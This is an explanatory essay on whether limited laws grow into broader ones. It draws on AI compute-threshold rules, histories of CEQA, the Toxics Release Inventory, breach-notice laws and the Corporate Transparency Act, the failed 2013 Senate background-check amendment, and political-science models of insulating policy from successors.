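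Suppose a law covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose also that a training run of that size costs $100 million when the law passes, and that the cost then falls by a third every year. The table compares what happens to this threshold with what happens to one set at $100 million of spending.

| Years after the law passes | Cost of reaching 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
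|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $44 million | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 4 | $20 million | 5.1 × 10^26 |
| 6 | $9 million | 11 × 10^26 |

A company with $20 million to spend on training is far below the computing threshold when the law passes, but can reach it four years later even if no one amends the law. The spending threshold has the opposite problem, because after six years a company could train a model with 11 times as much computing power and still only just reach it.

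Forecasts suggest many more models will pass the fixed thresholds now in use. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 ranged from about 60 to more than 500. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated 81 by the end of 2028.

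These forecasts count models, though, and one company can train many. Much of the growth may come from the leading companies training more and larger models, which would give them more to report without bringing new companies under the law.

Ball and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz debated an early version of SB 1047 and disagreed about how many companies it would affect. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that performed as well. Ball expected start-ups to reach that level as computing became cheaper and training methods improved. Mowshowitz thought that only a handful of companies, such as Meta and Mistral, would have to worry. SB 53 deals with the problem through a revenue test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators added the test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

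The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as a possible systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass this threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

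A fixed threshold can also miss models it was meant to catch. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds count the computing power used to train a model but not to run it. A developer can stay below the limit by fine-tuning a smaller model, or by giving a model more computing power when it answers questions. The same law may therefore come to cover some fairly ordinary models while missing some very capable ones.

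### Other governments copy the law and add to it

The first government to pass a law gives others a text to copy and some evidence that companies can comply with it. A second legislature can add a duty or lower a threshold. Companies that operate in both places may follow the stricter version everywhere. The first government can then adopt that version too, at little extra cost to those companies.

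Courts also notice when many legislatures have adopted a change. According to Volokh, California's Supreme Court began dividing damages by each side's share of the fault partly because 25 state legislatures had already made that change. A legislature's decision can therefore affect people in a state where no legislator voted for it.

Laws may also stay limited because states copy one another. The privacy association IAPP wrote in *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* that SB 53 could signal more transparency laws, because businesses had strongly resisted attempts at comprehensive state AI laws. If so, other states might copy SB 53 instead of passing something broader.

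### How laws shrink

A law can remain in force and have little effect. On August 2, 2026, the European Union gained the power to demand access to frontier models, but the unit that evaluates them had only 36 staff, Stan reported. Two months later, the European Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Weak enforcement may eventually lead to demands for a stronger law, as in Volokh's marijuana example, but until then companies have less to fear from the law than its text suggests.

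Industry pressure can weaken a law before and after it passes. According to Transformer, Governor Newsom gave in to this pressure when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and the act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026). Supporters said the amendments would simplify the act and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and mainly bought Brussels more time.

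Legislators can also cut an agency's budget without touching the law it enforces. Ball expects the threat of a cut to push the Frontier Model Division to do more, but the same threat could make it do less if the legislators in charge were friendly to AI companies. One cut can also make the next easier. Volokh notes that some people oppose limiting Social Security or Medicare to the poor because the programs would then have fewer and poorer beneficiaries to defend them.

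State and federal policy can move in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that US federal policy had shifted toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

Repeal is harder, because it usually requires a new vote and the law may have gained defenders. But a successful repeal can lead to others. In 1923 New York repealed its state prohibition law, only four years after more than three-quarters of state legislatures had ratified national Prohibition. According to a history Volokh cites, the victory greatly encouraged opponents of Prohibition, because it was the first time they had beaten a movement that had seemed invincible.

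## Do limited laws usually grow?

Nobody has measured how often limited laws grow. Research on US laws in general shows that Congress often amends them but seldom repeals them, and that some changes expand them while others narrow them. The same is true of four laws that at first mainly required studies or reports.

### How often Congress changes its laws

Cross (2025), in *The Amended Statute*, counted nearly half a million amendments to federal statutes since the country's founding, using more than 700 searches of the official record of acts of Congress. Congress made none through the 1830s and now makes more than 8,000 a year. But one act can contain thousands of amendments, and an amendment that corrects a date counts the same as one that doubles a law's coverage.

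Federal law as a whole has grown too. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New dataset reveals how US law has grown more complex*, the part of the US Code on public health and welfare was relatively small a century ago and is now one of the largest. But Congress keeps passing new laws, so the code would grow even if nobody expanded the existing ones.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) look only at significant laws and ask why some keep their original terms while Congress soon strengthens or weakens others. They find that Congress is more likely to amend a law that passed under divided government, when no party controlled the presidency and both chambers, or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Laws written by a diverse coalition are less durable than those written by a strong, united one, which can write the law it wants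 and protect it from later changes. Later elections and court rulings also affect the odds of amendment. According to a summary of their project on Grantome, a database of research grants, simpler and less divisive laws last longer.

These findings are mixed on whether limited laws last unchanged. A limited law is often simple, which should help it last. But sponsors often keep a law small to win over legislators who would rather have no law at all, and Congress tends to reopen laws that depend on that kind of coalition. Knowing this doesn't tell a worried moderate whether the law will grow or shrink. The project summary suggests looking at who supports the amendment. Amendments backed by the law's original supporters probably strengthen it, while those backed by its original opponents probably weaken it.

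### How programs die and why repeals fail

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the survival of federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program was more likely to shrink or die when the party that had created it lost seats in Congress. Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, said in a Niskanen Center interview that their results showed a program had a 4% to 5% chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years, and about a 1% chance each year after that. At those early rates, between 34% and 40% of programs would die or change form within a decade.

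That high rate of change combines programs that ended with programs that turned into something else, so it doesn't measure how often programs expand. A program's budget can also grow without either happening. Spending programs also differ from most limited AI laws. A spending program pays people who will defend it, whereas a disclosure law imposes costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits thinly across the public. The disclosure law may therefore have fewer committed defenders when someone tries to cut it.

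Formal repeal is rare. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes a study in which he and Nate Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into new laws, amendments, reauthorizations, appropriations and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after the study controlled for other features of the bills.

Ragusa gives several reasons why laws are hard to repeal. Legislators who write a new law can adjust its terms until enough of their colleagues agree, but a repeal offers them only the choice between the current law and whatever came before it. People who benefit from the law will fight to keep it, and the party that passed it will not want to give its rivals a victory. A law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years, after which the chance drops sharply. Repeal is also more likely when the majority party is united and has just returned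 to power after a long time in the minority. Republicans met both conditions after the 1994 election, and Congress then repealed several landmark laws, including the national speed limit.

A law can shrink a great deal without being repealed. In 2017, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, but cut its penalty for going without insurance to zero. Scheffler (2024) finds that Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of the act's most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. The act is now far more modest than the one Obama signed. Scheffler traces these cutbacks partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs," in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo.

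Something similar happened to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Ragusa expected its clean-energy subsidies to be hard to repeal outright, partly because many of them went to Republican districts. In July 2025 Congress kept the act but ended or shortened many of its clean-energy tax credits.

The Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act were large from the start, so they show little about how often small laws grow. But they show that a low repeal rate is poor evidence that laws only get bigger.

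### Four laws that changed

The table lists some of the main changes to two Californian and two federal laws that required studies or reporting.

| Law | Change | Who made it | Years after passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Environmental Quality Act (1970) | Extended to private projects | State supreme court | 2 |
| California Environmental Quality Act | Ten kinds of project exempted | Legislature and governor | 55 |
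| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | 286 chemicals added | Federal agency | 8 |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Seven industries added | Federal agency | 11 |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Reporting relaxed | Federal agency | 20 |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Earlier reporting rules restored | Congress | 22 |
| California breach-notice law (2002) | Medical data added | Legislature and governor | 5 |
| California breach-notice law | 30-day deadline added | Legislature and governor | 23 |
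| Corporate Transparency Act (2021) | US companies exempted | Federal agency | 4 |

Courts and agencies made five of these nine changes without a vote in the legislature. Three of the five widened a law, and the other two narrowed one.

### California's Environmental Quality Act

The 1970 act, known as CEQA, required public agencies to report on the environmental effects of projects they intended to carry out. It was unclear whether a private building that needed a government permit also counted as a project. The question reached the courts when Mono County approved a private development at Mammoth Lakes without an environmental report.

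In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), the California Supreme Court ruled six to one that the California Environmental Quality Act covered private projects that needed a permit. The majority reasoned that the legislature had meant the act to protect the environment as fully as its wording could reasonably allow. Justice Sullivan, the only dissenter, replied that judges had no power to rewrite a statute to match an intention it did not express. The legislature could have reversed the ruling but instead amended the act that December to confirm that it covered private projects.

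People disagree about whether the court expanded the law or just read it correctly. The legislature had modeled CEQA closely on a federal act that already applied to government permits for private projects, so the ruling should not have been a great surprise. But few people could have predicted how much the act would matter, and its importance was unclear at first, according to *CEQA's Substantive Mandate Clouded by Appellate Court*, a commentary in a legal journal. Lower courts later turned the court's language about full protection into a general rule that state agencies must give environmental values the most weight when they evaluate projects.

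Later rulings applied the act to more activities. In 1976 an appeals court required environmental reports for private logging plans, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Arcata Nat'l Corp* (1976). The defendants argued that the state's forestry law governed logging, but the court answered that the two laws supplemented each other and that agencies had to follow both.

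The legislature made its largest cuts to CEQA on June 30, 2025. Two bills signed that day exempted ten new categories of project, including some urban housing, health clinics, childcare centers and advanced manufacturing plants in industrial zones, according to Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *CA Governor Signs Bills Enacting Major CEQA Reforms to Accelerate Development* (2025). The law firm Allen Matkins notes that Governor Newsom had refused to approve the state budget without the bills. They also included provisions from a measure by Senator Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53.

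Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seismic Changes to CEQA?* (2025) describes the changes to CEQA as some of the most far-reaching since 1970. Governor Jerry Brown tried something similar in 2016 and failed. A court ruling widened the act within two years of its passage, but cutting it back this far took more than fifty years and a governor willing to hold up the budget.

CEQA is therefore a good example for people who fear expansion, and OpenAI used it as one when it warned California's legislators about SB 53. The original act left an important term unclear and let people challenge projects in court. Judges would have fewer chances to widen a law that listed duties precisely and did not let private parties sue.

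### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers with at least ten employees had to report each year their releases of any of about 320 toxic chemicals that they made or used in large enough amounts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures.

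The statute let the EPA add chemicals and industries by rule. In 1994 the agency added 286 chemicals and chemical categories, nearly doubling the list. In 1997 it added seven industries, including metal mining, coal mining and electric utilities. In 1999 it lowered the reporting thresholds for some chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Congress also widened the inventory, with a 1990 law that required companies to report on recycling and pollution prevention.

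In December 2006, under President George W. Bush, the EPA loosened the reporting rules. Companies that produced only a small amount of a chemical as waste could already use a short form, which didn't require detailed figures for releases. The EPA raised the limit for most chemicals from 500 pounds a year to 5,000, as long as the company released no more than 2,000 pounds of the chemical. Congress restored the old rules in March 2009 through a spending law. Ten years later, Congress added 172 of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS to the list that companies must report.

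The inventory grew substantially, with one interruption. An opponent who predicted in 1986 that it would cover more chemicals and companies would have been right. But it still requires only reports and has never limited how much a factory may release, although other laws do. The fear of more paperwork was therefore better founded than the fear that the inventory itself would become a system of pollution controls.

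### Breach-notice laws

California's 2002 breach-notice law, which took effect in July 2003, required businesses and state agencies to tell people when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. It covered a short list of data, mainly a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a bank or card number with its access code.

California's legislature has amended its data breach notification law many times. It extended the law to cover medical and health insurance information in 2007, online passwords in 2013, and later passport numbers, fingerprints and other biometric data, and genetic data. Under a 2011 amendment, a business must also send the notice to the Attorney General if the breach affects more than 500 Californians. The original law required notice without unreasonable delay but set no fixed deadline until 2025, when the legislature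 gave businesses 30 days to notify the people affected, with some exceptions.

Other states copied the law, especially after the data broker ChoicePoint revealed in 2005 that criminals had obtained records on more than 100,000 people. Alabama became the last state to pass a breach-notice law in 2018. Many states added duties of their own, so a national company had to follow 50 versions of a law that had started in one state. Of the four laws, this one most strongly supports the fear that other states will copy a limited law.

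California also went beyond requiring businesses to notify people of breaches. In 2004 the legislature passed a separate law requiring businesses to take reasonable steps to protect personal data. A 2018 privacy law let consumers sue for $100 to $750 each if a business's poor security led to certain breaches. This sequence is consistent with a slippery slope, but it doesn't prove that the first law caused the others. The notices may have helped the later laws pass by showing the public how often companies lost data, but concern about identity theft was already growing, and legislators might have acted anyway.

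### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to make it harder to launder money through anonymous companies. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them, and the Treasury expected about 32 million to file in the first year. Companies began filing in January 2024, and opponents challenged the act in several courts.

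In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the act, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. This removed well over 99% of the companies the act had covered. Congress did not vote on the change. The new administration used a power in the act that lets the Treasury exempt kinds of company whose reports would neither serve the public interest nor be very useful to the government.

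The EPA used delegated rulemaking to nearly double a list of chemicals, while the Treasury used it to exempt almost everyone from a reporting duty. A future administration may be able to make the companies report again. Businesses that paid lawyers to prepare their reports before March 2025 wasted most of that money. According to the summary of Maltzman and Shipan's research on Grantome, anyone who expects Congress to rescind or revise a law has less reason to invest in complying with it.

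### Remembered laws and missing ones

These four histories can't show how often laws grow, because they were chosen to include both directions. A different four, perhaps including the federal law on reporting cyber incidents, would give a different balance. People arguing about a new bill usually pick less balanced examples. A law that expanded for decades affects many people and gives opponents a familiar warning, while few people remember a reporting duty that an agency quietly dropped.

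Patashnik described a similar error in the interview with the Niskanen Center. Many people believe that government programs last forever because they think of survivors such as Social Security and the interstate highways, not the dull programs that ended. For the same reason, anyone who judges limited laws by CEQA will overestimate how often they grow.

Counts of enacted laws can also understate the risk of expansion, because legislators may block the bills that seem most likely to grow. Suppose legislators consider 100 limited bills. Half have a 60% chance of expanding if they pass, and half have a 10% chance. If all 100 passed, about 35 would expand. If legislators instead blocked 40 of the riskier bills, about 11 of the 60 that passed would expand, or 18%. A researcher who studied only those 60 would conclude that the fear was exaggerated, even though the rate was low partly because legislators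 had acted on that fear.

If legislators are good at spotting risky bills, the bills they block would probably have grown more often, if enacted, than the laws they pass. But if they block bills because of a frightening comparison or pressure from a lobby, the blocked bills might have grown no more often. We can't tell which is true from the laws that passed.

Close referendums provide a better comparison, because a measure that barely passes is probably much like one that barely fails. In US states since 1900, just under 80% of measures that barely passed were in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed measures passed years or decades later. Similarly, in local votes on land conservation, places that narrowly rejected a measure later passed more such measures than places that narrowly approved one.

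Blocking a law therefore often works for a very long time, but not always. A moderate who rejects a limited law they like may lose its benefits for decades, so the test for rejecting such a law should not treat the loss as brief. The state referendums show some signs that one step leads to another on the same policy, but the effect seems small. They do not show whether passing one law encourages different laws on the same subject, as the breach-notice law may have done in California.

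### What rate of growth does the evidence support?

The evidence does not show what percentage of limited laws grow. Cross counts all amendments, not just those that expand a law. Maltzman and Shipan explain when significant laws change but do not give a rate of expansion. The 34% to 40% figure for programs includes programs that died. None of this research separates limited laws from broad ones.

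An important law will probably change at some point, but it will not necessarily grow. Three of the four reporting laws grew substantially, though two of those were also cut back for a time. The fourth shrank almost to nothing within five years. The laws that grew mostly did so by covering more companies or projects, or by requiring more kinds of information. California also added rules on data security, but through separate laws.

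Even a reliable estimate of how often limited laws grow would not settle whether to reject one, because that depends on how much passing it raises the chance of a broad law. The estimate would also include small changes, such as adding a chemical to a list, that may fall far short of the broad law the opponent fears.

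## Did this fear defeat the 2013 gun background-check bill?

On April 17, 2013, the US Senate voted 54 to 46 for an amendment that would have required background checks on more gun sales. Senators had agreed that it would need 60 votes, so it failed. The amendment would have banned a federal gun registry and made violations punishable by prison, yet many opponents said it would lead to a registry.

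### What the amendment covered

Federal law required licensed dealers to check whether a buyer could legally own a gun, but not private sellers who sold to someone in their own state. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Senate Democrats responded with a bill, S. 649, that would have extended the checks to most private sales. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, proposed a narrower version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control Legislation in the 113th Congress* (2014), their version would have covered private sales only at gun shows or when the buyer or seller had advertised, online or in print.

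The amendment, Manchin, Toomey and colleagues' *Public Safety and Second Amendment Rights Protection Act of 2013*, would have required a seller to take the gun to a licensed dealer, who would check the buyer as if the gun came from the dealer's own stock. It would have exempted transfers between relatives as distant as first cousins, and sales between neighbors unless they took place at a gun show or followed an advertisement.

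Manchin and Toomey also tried to keep the law from being expanded. Their amendment would have barred the Attorney General from centralizing dealers' records of gun sales, with up to 15 years in prison for anyone who knowingly broke that rule. The Attorney General could have written regulations, but not ones requiring private sellers to keep records. Another clause stated that nothing in the amendment allowed a federal registry, "directly or indirectly."

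Four Republicans voted for the amendment and 41 against, while Democrats split 48 to 5, according to ProPublica. One of the five was the majority leader, Harry Reid, who supported the amendment but voted no so that he could call another vote later. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) therefore put its real support at 55. If at least five of the other 45 senators voted no only because they feared a registry, that fear was enough to defeat the amendment.

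### How likely was a registry?

Congress had already banned a general gun registry in the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986. The act forbids new federal regulations that require dealers to send their sales records to a government facility or that set up a system for registering guns, gun owners or gun sales. It restrains the agencies that write regulations, but a later Congress can repeal it. The 2013 amendment would have added a prison term.

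Under President Clinton, the FBI kept a log of background checks for 90 days so that it could audit the system. Starting in the 2004 budget year, Congress required the FBI to destroy the records of approved buyers within 24 hours. The FBI and the states ran more than 105 million checks between late 1998 and 2010, and no national registry followed.

Gun owners did have some reason to worry about registration itself. In 1976, Washington, D.C., required residents to register their guns and then refused to register any more handguns, so the city used the register to enforce a handgun ban. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2008. Machine gun owners have had to register their guns with the federal government since 1934, and the 1986 act banned private possession of new machine guns. But owners could keep the ones they had already registered, and about 182,600 were still available for sale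 to civilians in 2007.

The amendment would have made a registry slightly easier to build, because dealers would have kept records of many more private sales. But a later government would still have had to repeal or break the 1986 ban to build one. The amendment therefore probably increased the risk only slightly, though a gun owner who expected little benefit from the checks might have thought even that too much.

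### What opponents said about a registry

Senator Ted Cruz conceded that the amendment would not create a registry but warned that it would encourage later attempts to allow one, according to Talking Points Memo's *Ted Cruz Admits Background Check Bill Doesn’t Seek To Create Gun Registry*. Senator Chuck Grassley argued in *Prepared Floor Statement of Senator Chuck Grassley* that the amendment's checks on only some private sales would lead to political pressure to cover them all, and that universal checks would then need a registry to enforce them. In another speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Safe Communities, Safe Schools Act of 2013* (2013), Grassley said that registration had led to confiscation in other countries.

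Grassley based his claim about enforcement on a memo by Greg Ridgeway, deputy director of the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. In *Summary of Select Firearm Violence Prevention Strategies* (2013), he wrote that the effectiveness of universal checks depended on reducing straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone else. That would require gun registration and an easy way to transfer guns legally. Ridgeway cited a 2000 study that linked 47% of crime guns to straw purchases and 26% to theft, neither of which a check at a gun show would stop.

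NRA-ILA (2013), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cited the memo as evidence that the amendment would "open the door" to a national registry. President Obama accused the gun lobby of lying about the bill. NRA-ILA replied that it had only reported what the institute had concluded.

The memo did not propose a registry. Ridgeway dated it January 4, three months before Manchin and Toomey announced their amendment, and called it a cursory summary. Ridgeway also cited research that found fewer illegal sales at gun shows in states that required documentation for every transfer, so checks might do some good without a national registry. But the memo supported one step in Grassley's argument, because if the new checks disappointed their supporters, they could cite an official document that already named registration as the remedy.

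Opponents could also see that some of the amendment's supporters wanted much stricter gun laws. Senator Charles Schumer, who had helped negotiate the compromise, cosponsored Senator Dianne Feinstein's proposed ban on many semiautomatic rifles, which she offered on the day of the vote and which got only 40 votes. Feinstein said in a speech in the Congressional Record that the ban would have let owners keep their existing guns and would not have required registration.

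### Voters who expected confiscation and still wanted checks

Two weeks before the vote, 91% of voters supported background checks for all gun buyers, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Background Checks Could Lead to Gun Confiscation* (2013). In the same poll, 48% of voters said the government would use information from the checks to confiscate legally owned guns, while 38% said it would not.

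| Group | Support checks for all buyers | Expect confiscation | Minimum share who do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 91% | 48% | 39% |
| Republicans | 88% | 61% | 49% |
| Gun-owning households | 88% | 53% | 41% |

The last column follows from the other two. Only 12% of Republicans did not support the checks, so at least 49% must have supported them while expecting confiscation. Peter Brown of the Quinnipiac poll pointed out that some of those who expected confiscation might have been hoping for it, but that is probably true of few Republicans or gun owners.

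Most voters who believed that checks would lead to confiscation, then, still did not oppose the checks. Some may have thought confiscation would happen anyway, though the pollsters did not ask how likely they thought it was without the checks. Others may have answered without thinking the question through.

In ABC News/Washington Post's *Support for Gun Checks Stays High* (2013), 86% favored checks at gun shows and online, a proposal closer to the actual amendment. A registry had far less support, but 41% of likely voters still told Rasmussen Reports (2013) that the federal government should keep a list of all gun owners.

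### How to tell the fear from other causes

Senators may have voted no for several reasons besides fear of a registry. For each possible reason, the table shows whether a registry ban should have won votes and what else should have changed senators' votes.

| Possible cause | Would a registry ban win votes? | What else should change votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a registry | Yes, if senators expect the ban to last | A ban that is harder to repeal |
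| Pressure from the NRA | Only if the NRA drops its opposition | A promise not to count the vote against senators |
| Voters with strong views on guns | Only if those voters believe the ban | Retirement, or a long wait until the next election |
| Distrust of President Obama | Probably not | A different president |
| Dislike of the checks | No | Removing the new checks |

The bill's ban on a gun registry seems to have mattered to Senator John McCain, who voted yes. He quoted the ban in a speech in the Congressional Record and promised to oppose any amendment that would create a registry. But he had long supported limited background checks, so the ban may have kept a supporter rather than won over an opponent.

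The bill's ban on a gun registry won few votes, but opponents may have sincerely feared a registry and not trusted the ban. A later Congress could have repealed it as easily as the 1986 ban. In *The Problems of Toomey-Manchin*, the gun-rights lawyer David Kopel also argued that the amendment defined registration too narrowly. The provision carrying a prison term named only the Attorney General, so it was less clear what would happen if another department collected the records.

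Senator Lamar Alexander seems to be the best example of the fear of expansion. In *Alexander Votes Against Assault Weapons Ban and Background Check Expansion*, he said that the amendment "could easily evolve into a national gun registry." But six days earlier, he had objected that the checks would be too broad, vague and ineffective. Grassley also argued that criminals would evade the checks and that the amendment would not have prevented the Newtown shooting. A ban on registries would not have answered any of these other objections.

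The NRA's letter to senators a week before the vote is also consistent with dislike of the checks themselves. In *Letter from NRA Institute for Legislative Action Executive Director Chris Cox* (2013), Cox objected that the checks would burden honest gun owners without reducing violent crime, and he did not mention a registry. He warned that the NRA would consider the vote when it rated candidates. Manchin later claimed that the amendment would have passed easily without that warning, according to Democracy Now!'s *Sen. Manchin Blames NRA for Failure of Background Check Measure*.

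Manchin had an obvious reason to blame the NRA. Even if he was right, that does not explain why the NRA opposed the amendment. Volokh argues in *Slippery Slope Arguments and the Role of Ideological Advocacy Groups* that a group like the NRA can reasonably fight modest laws because passing them may strengthen its opponents. The NRA could therefore have opposed the amendment because it feared a broader law, even if senators voted no because they feared the NRA.

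The NRA's history suggests that its opposition had more to do with politics than with fear of a registry. According to Trumble, Erickson and Kessler, in *Why Universal Background Checks Can’t Lead to a Federal Gun Registry*, the NRA's Wayne LaPierre urged Congress in 1999 to require instant checks on all private gun sales. The 1986 ban on a federal registry was already in force, so a weaker legal barrier cannot explain why he opposed such checks in 2013.

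Senators also had reason to fear voters who cared intensely about guns, even if those voters were few. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2013) reported that angry comments filled Toomey's Facebook page within minutes of the vote and that some conservatives promised to remove him in 2016. Four Democrats besides Reid voted no, and three of them held seats up for election in 2014 in states Obama had lost. Toomey won reelection in 2016 despite the threats.

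Toomey attributed the defeat partly to some Republicans who "did not want to be seen helping the president," HuffPost reported. He also told MSNBC that early leaks had led to false descriptions of the bill, according to The Washington Times (2013). Distrust of a president can lead people to fear that a law will be expanded, since the president appoints the officials who will enforce it. In a February poll reported in Reason's *Poll* (2013), 92% of voters supported background checks, but slightly more voters said the NRA reflected their views on guns than said Obama did.

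Grassley and Cruz offered an alternative the same day that improved the existing system without requiring checks on private sales. It won 52 votes, including those of nine Democrats and all but two Republicans, according to Grassley (2013). Republican dislike of the new checks would explain this result. But the alternative also removed the first step toward a registry, so the fear of expansion would explain it just as well. The Senate never voted on identical background checks with and without a strong registry ban, which would have been a clearer test.

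Most opponents would probably have voted no even if a registry had been impossible, because the leading ones objected to the checks themselves. Fear of a registry may still have decided the result, since the amendment fell only five votes short, but there is no good evidence that five senators would have switched without that fear.

### Why a gun law passed in 2022

In June 2022, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The act added a search of juvenile and mental health records for gun buyers under 21, made straw purchasing and gun trafficking federal crimes, and funded mental health services and state crisis programs. It did not require checks on private sales in general.

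The Senate passed the act 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor. Seven of them had voted against the 2013 amendment, including Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, and John Cornyn, who negotiated the act for the Republicans. The NRA opposed the act, and the president was again a Democrat. Neither was enough to stop a gun law in 2022, though senators may have feared the NRA more in 2013.

Other differences could explain the result. The act placed few new duties on ordinary gun owners, so senators who had disliked the 2013 checks could accept it more easily. It did not send private sales through dealers, which gave those who feared a registry less to object to. Only two of the 15 Republicans faced reelection that year, and four were retiring, so most had less reason to worry about angry voters. The requirement to contact state and local authorities about buyers under 21 also expires in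 2032 unless Congress renews it.

The 2022 act's reach did grow, through a change that had seemed minor. Congress had slightly reworded the definition of who sells guns as a business and therefore needs a license. In 2023, President Biden told the Attorney General to use the new wording to move as close to universal background checks as possible without another law. The next year, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that required more sellers to get licenses and run checks. Cornyn tried to overturn the rule, objecting that it went beyond what Congress had agreed to. A federal judge blocked the bureau from enforcing it in Texas.

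## Why do sponsors of limited laws and advocates of stronger ones also hold back?

A limited law can lose the support of people who want it. Its sponsors may worry about who will run it after them, and advocates of a broad law may worry that passing a weak one will end the chance of a stronger one. Most of the senators who voted down the 2013 background checks, though, probably disliked the checks themselves.

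### Sponsors who do not trust their successors

The political scientist Terry Moe described the sponsors' problem in a 1989 chapter on why American agencies work badly. The group that creates an agency does not own it, so after the next election the group's rivals may have the legal right to redirect or dismantle it. Moe calls this political uncertainty.

Today's winners therefore try to protect what they build. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, the winners write detailed rules that leave the agency little discretion. They prefer professionals to political appointees because professionals will defend their own independence. They limit politicians' oversight and move decisions toward the courts. These choices make the agency harder to capture but also clumsier, and the winners would never choose such a design on technical grounds.

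A clumsy law does not prove that its sponsors feared their successors, because opponents also demand procedures that slow an agency down. Moe's example is the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. Labor unions, unsure how long their influence would last, added rules to force the agency to act, while business groups bargained for a fragmented structure.

Moe worried mainly about rivals who would weaken an agency, much as the Treasury later severely weakened the Corporate Transparency Act. A moderate sponsor must also worry about current allies, who may want to go further. Rigid rules offer some protection against both, since an agency without discretion cannot drop or add duties.

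The moderate sponsor in the earlier example gains 5 from the limited law, loses 4 from the broad one, and puts the chance of the broad law at 10% if nothing passes. Suppose this sponsor now thinks expansion is 70% likely if the limited law passes. Passing the law is then worth −1.3, and dropping it is worth −0.4. Rigid procedures might cut the risk of expansion to 20%, but make the law work so badly that the sponsor gains only 2 from it. Passing this version is worth 0.8, so the sponsor should include the procedures. If they reduced the gain from the limited law to less than 0.5, the sponsor should drop the law.

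Nobody knows how often sponsors do abandon a law for this reason. A bill that its author never introduces leaves no vote to study.

### When is it worth tying a law down?

Rui de Figueiredo, another political scientist, thinks Moe's account fits fewer cases than it seems to. The model in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001) has two groups that repeatedly compete for power. The group in power runs its own program and decides whether to scrap its rival's. The first time it takes office, it can also insulate its program, which makes the program permanent but less valuable.

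The table gives a simplified version in which each group scraps its rival's program whenever it can. The figures show the share of its program's full value that a group receives over the long run.

| Share of time in power | Without insulation | With insulation that costs 30% of the value | With insulation that costs 60% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
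| 10% | 10% | 70% | 40% |

Two evenly matched groups will both insulate their policies if doing so means a 30% loss, and both will refuse if it means a 60% loss. At either level, a group that nearly always wins elections should never insulate, and one that nearly always loses always should. Greater uncertainty about the next election therefore does not always lead to more rigid laws, contrary to what Moe's account suggests. The version published in 2002 concludes that in systems with many veto points, such as the United States, only electorally weak groups will insulate their policies.

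Veto points matter because the protections are themselves part of a law, and successors can repeal a law. Repeal is hard in the United States but easy for a government with a parliamentary majority. In a parliamentary system, a group's better hope is that its rivals will spare its program if it spares theirs. Suppose a group values having its program alone in force at 1 and having both programs in force at β. If the group expects to hold power a share γ of the time, and counts each period's benefits at δ times those of the period before, it will spare its rival's program only if

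β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ).

With δ at 0.9, a group that expects to govern half the time will cooperate if β is at least 0.55. A group that expects to govern 90% of the time needs a β of at least 0.91, because it has little reason to fear retaliation. Cooperation requires both groups, so it is easiest when they have equal chances of governing.

De Figueiredo illustrates the results with two American cases. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of 30 Congresses and Democrats in five, and each party undid the other's tariffs. When the Democrats returned to power in the 1930s, they handed control of tariffs to the president to try to make their tariff cuts last.

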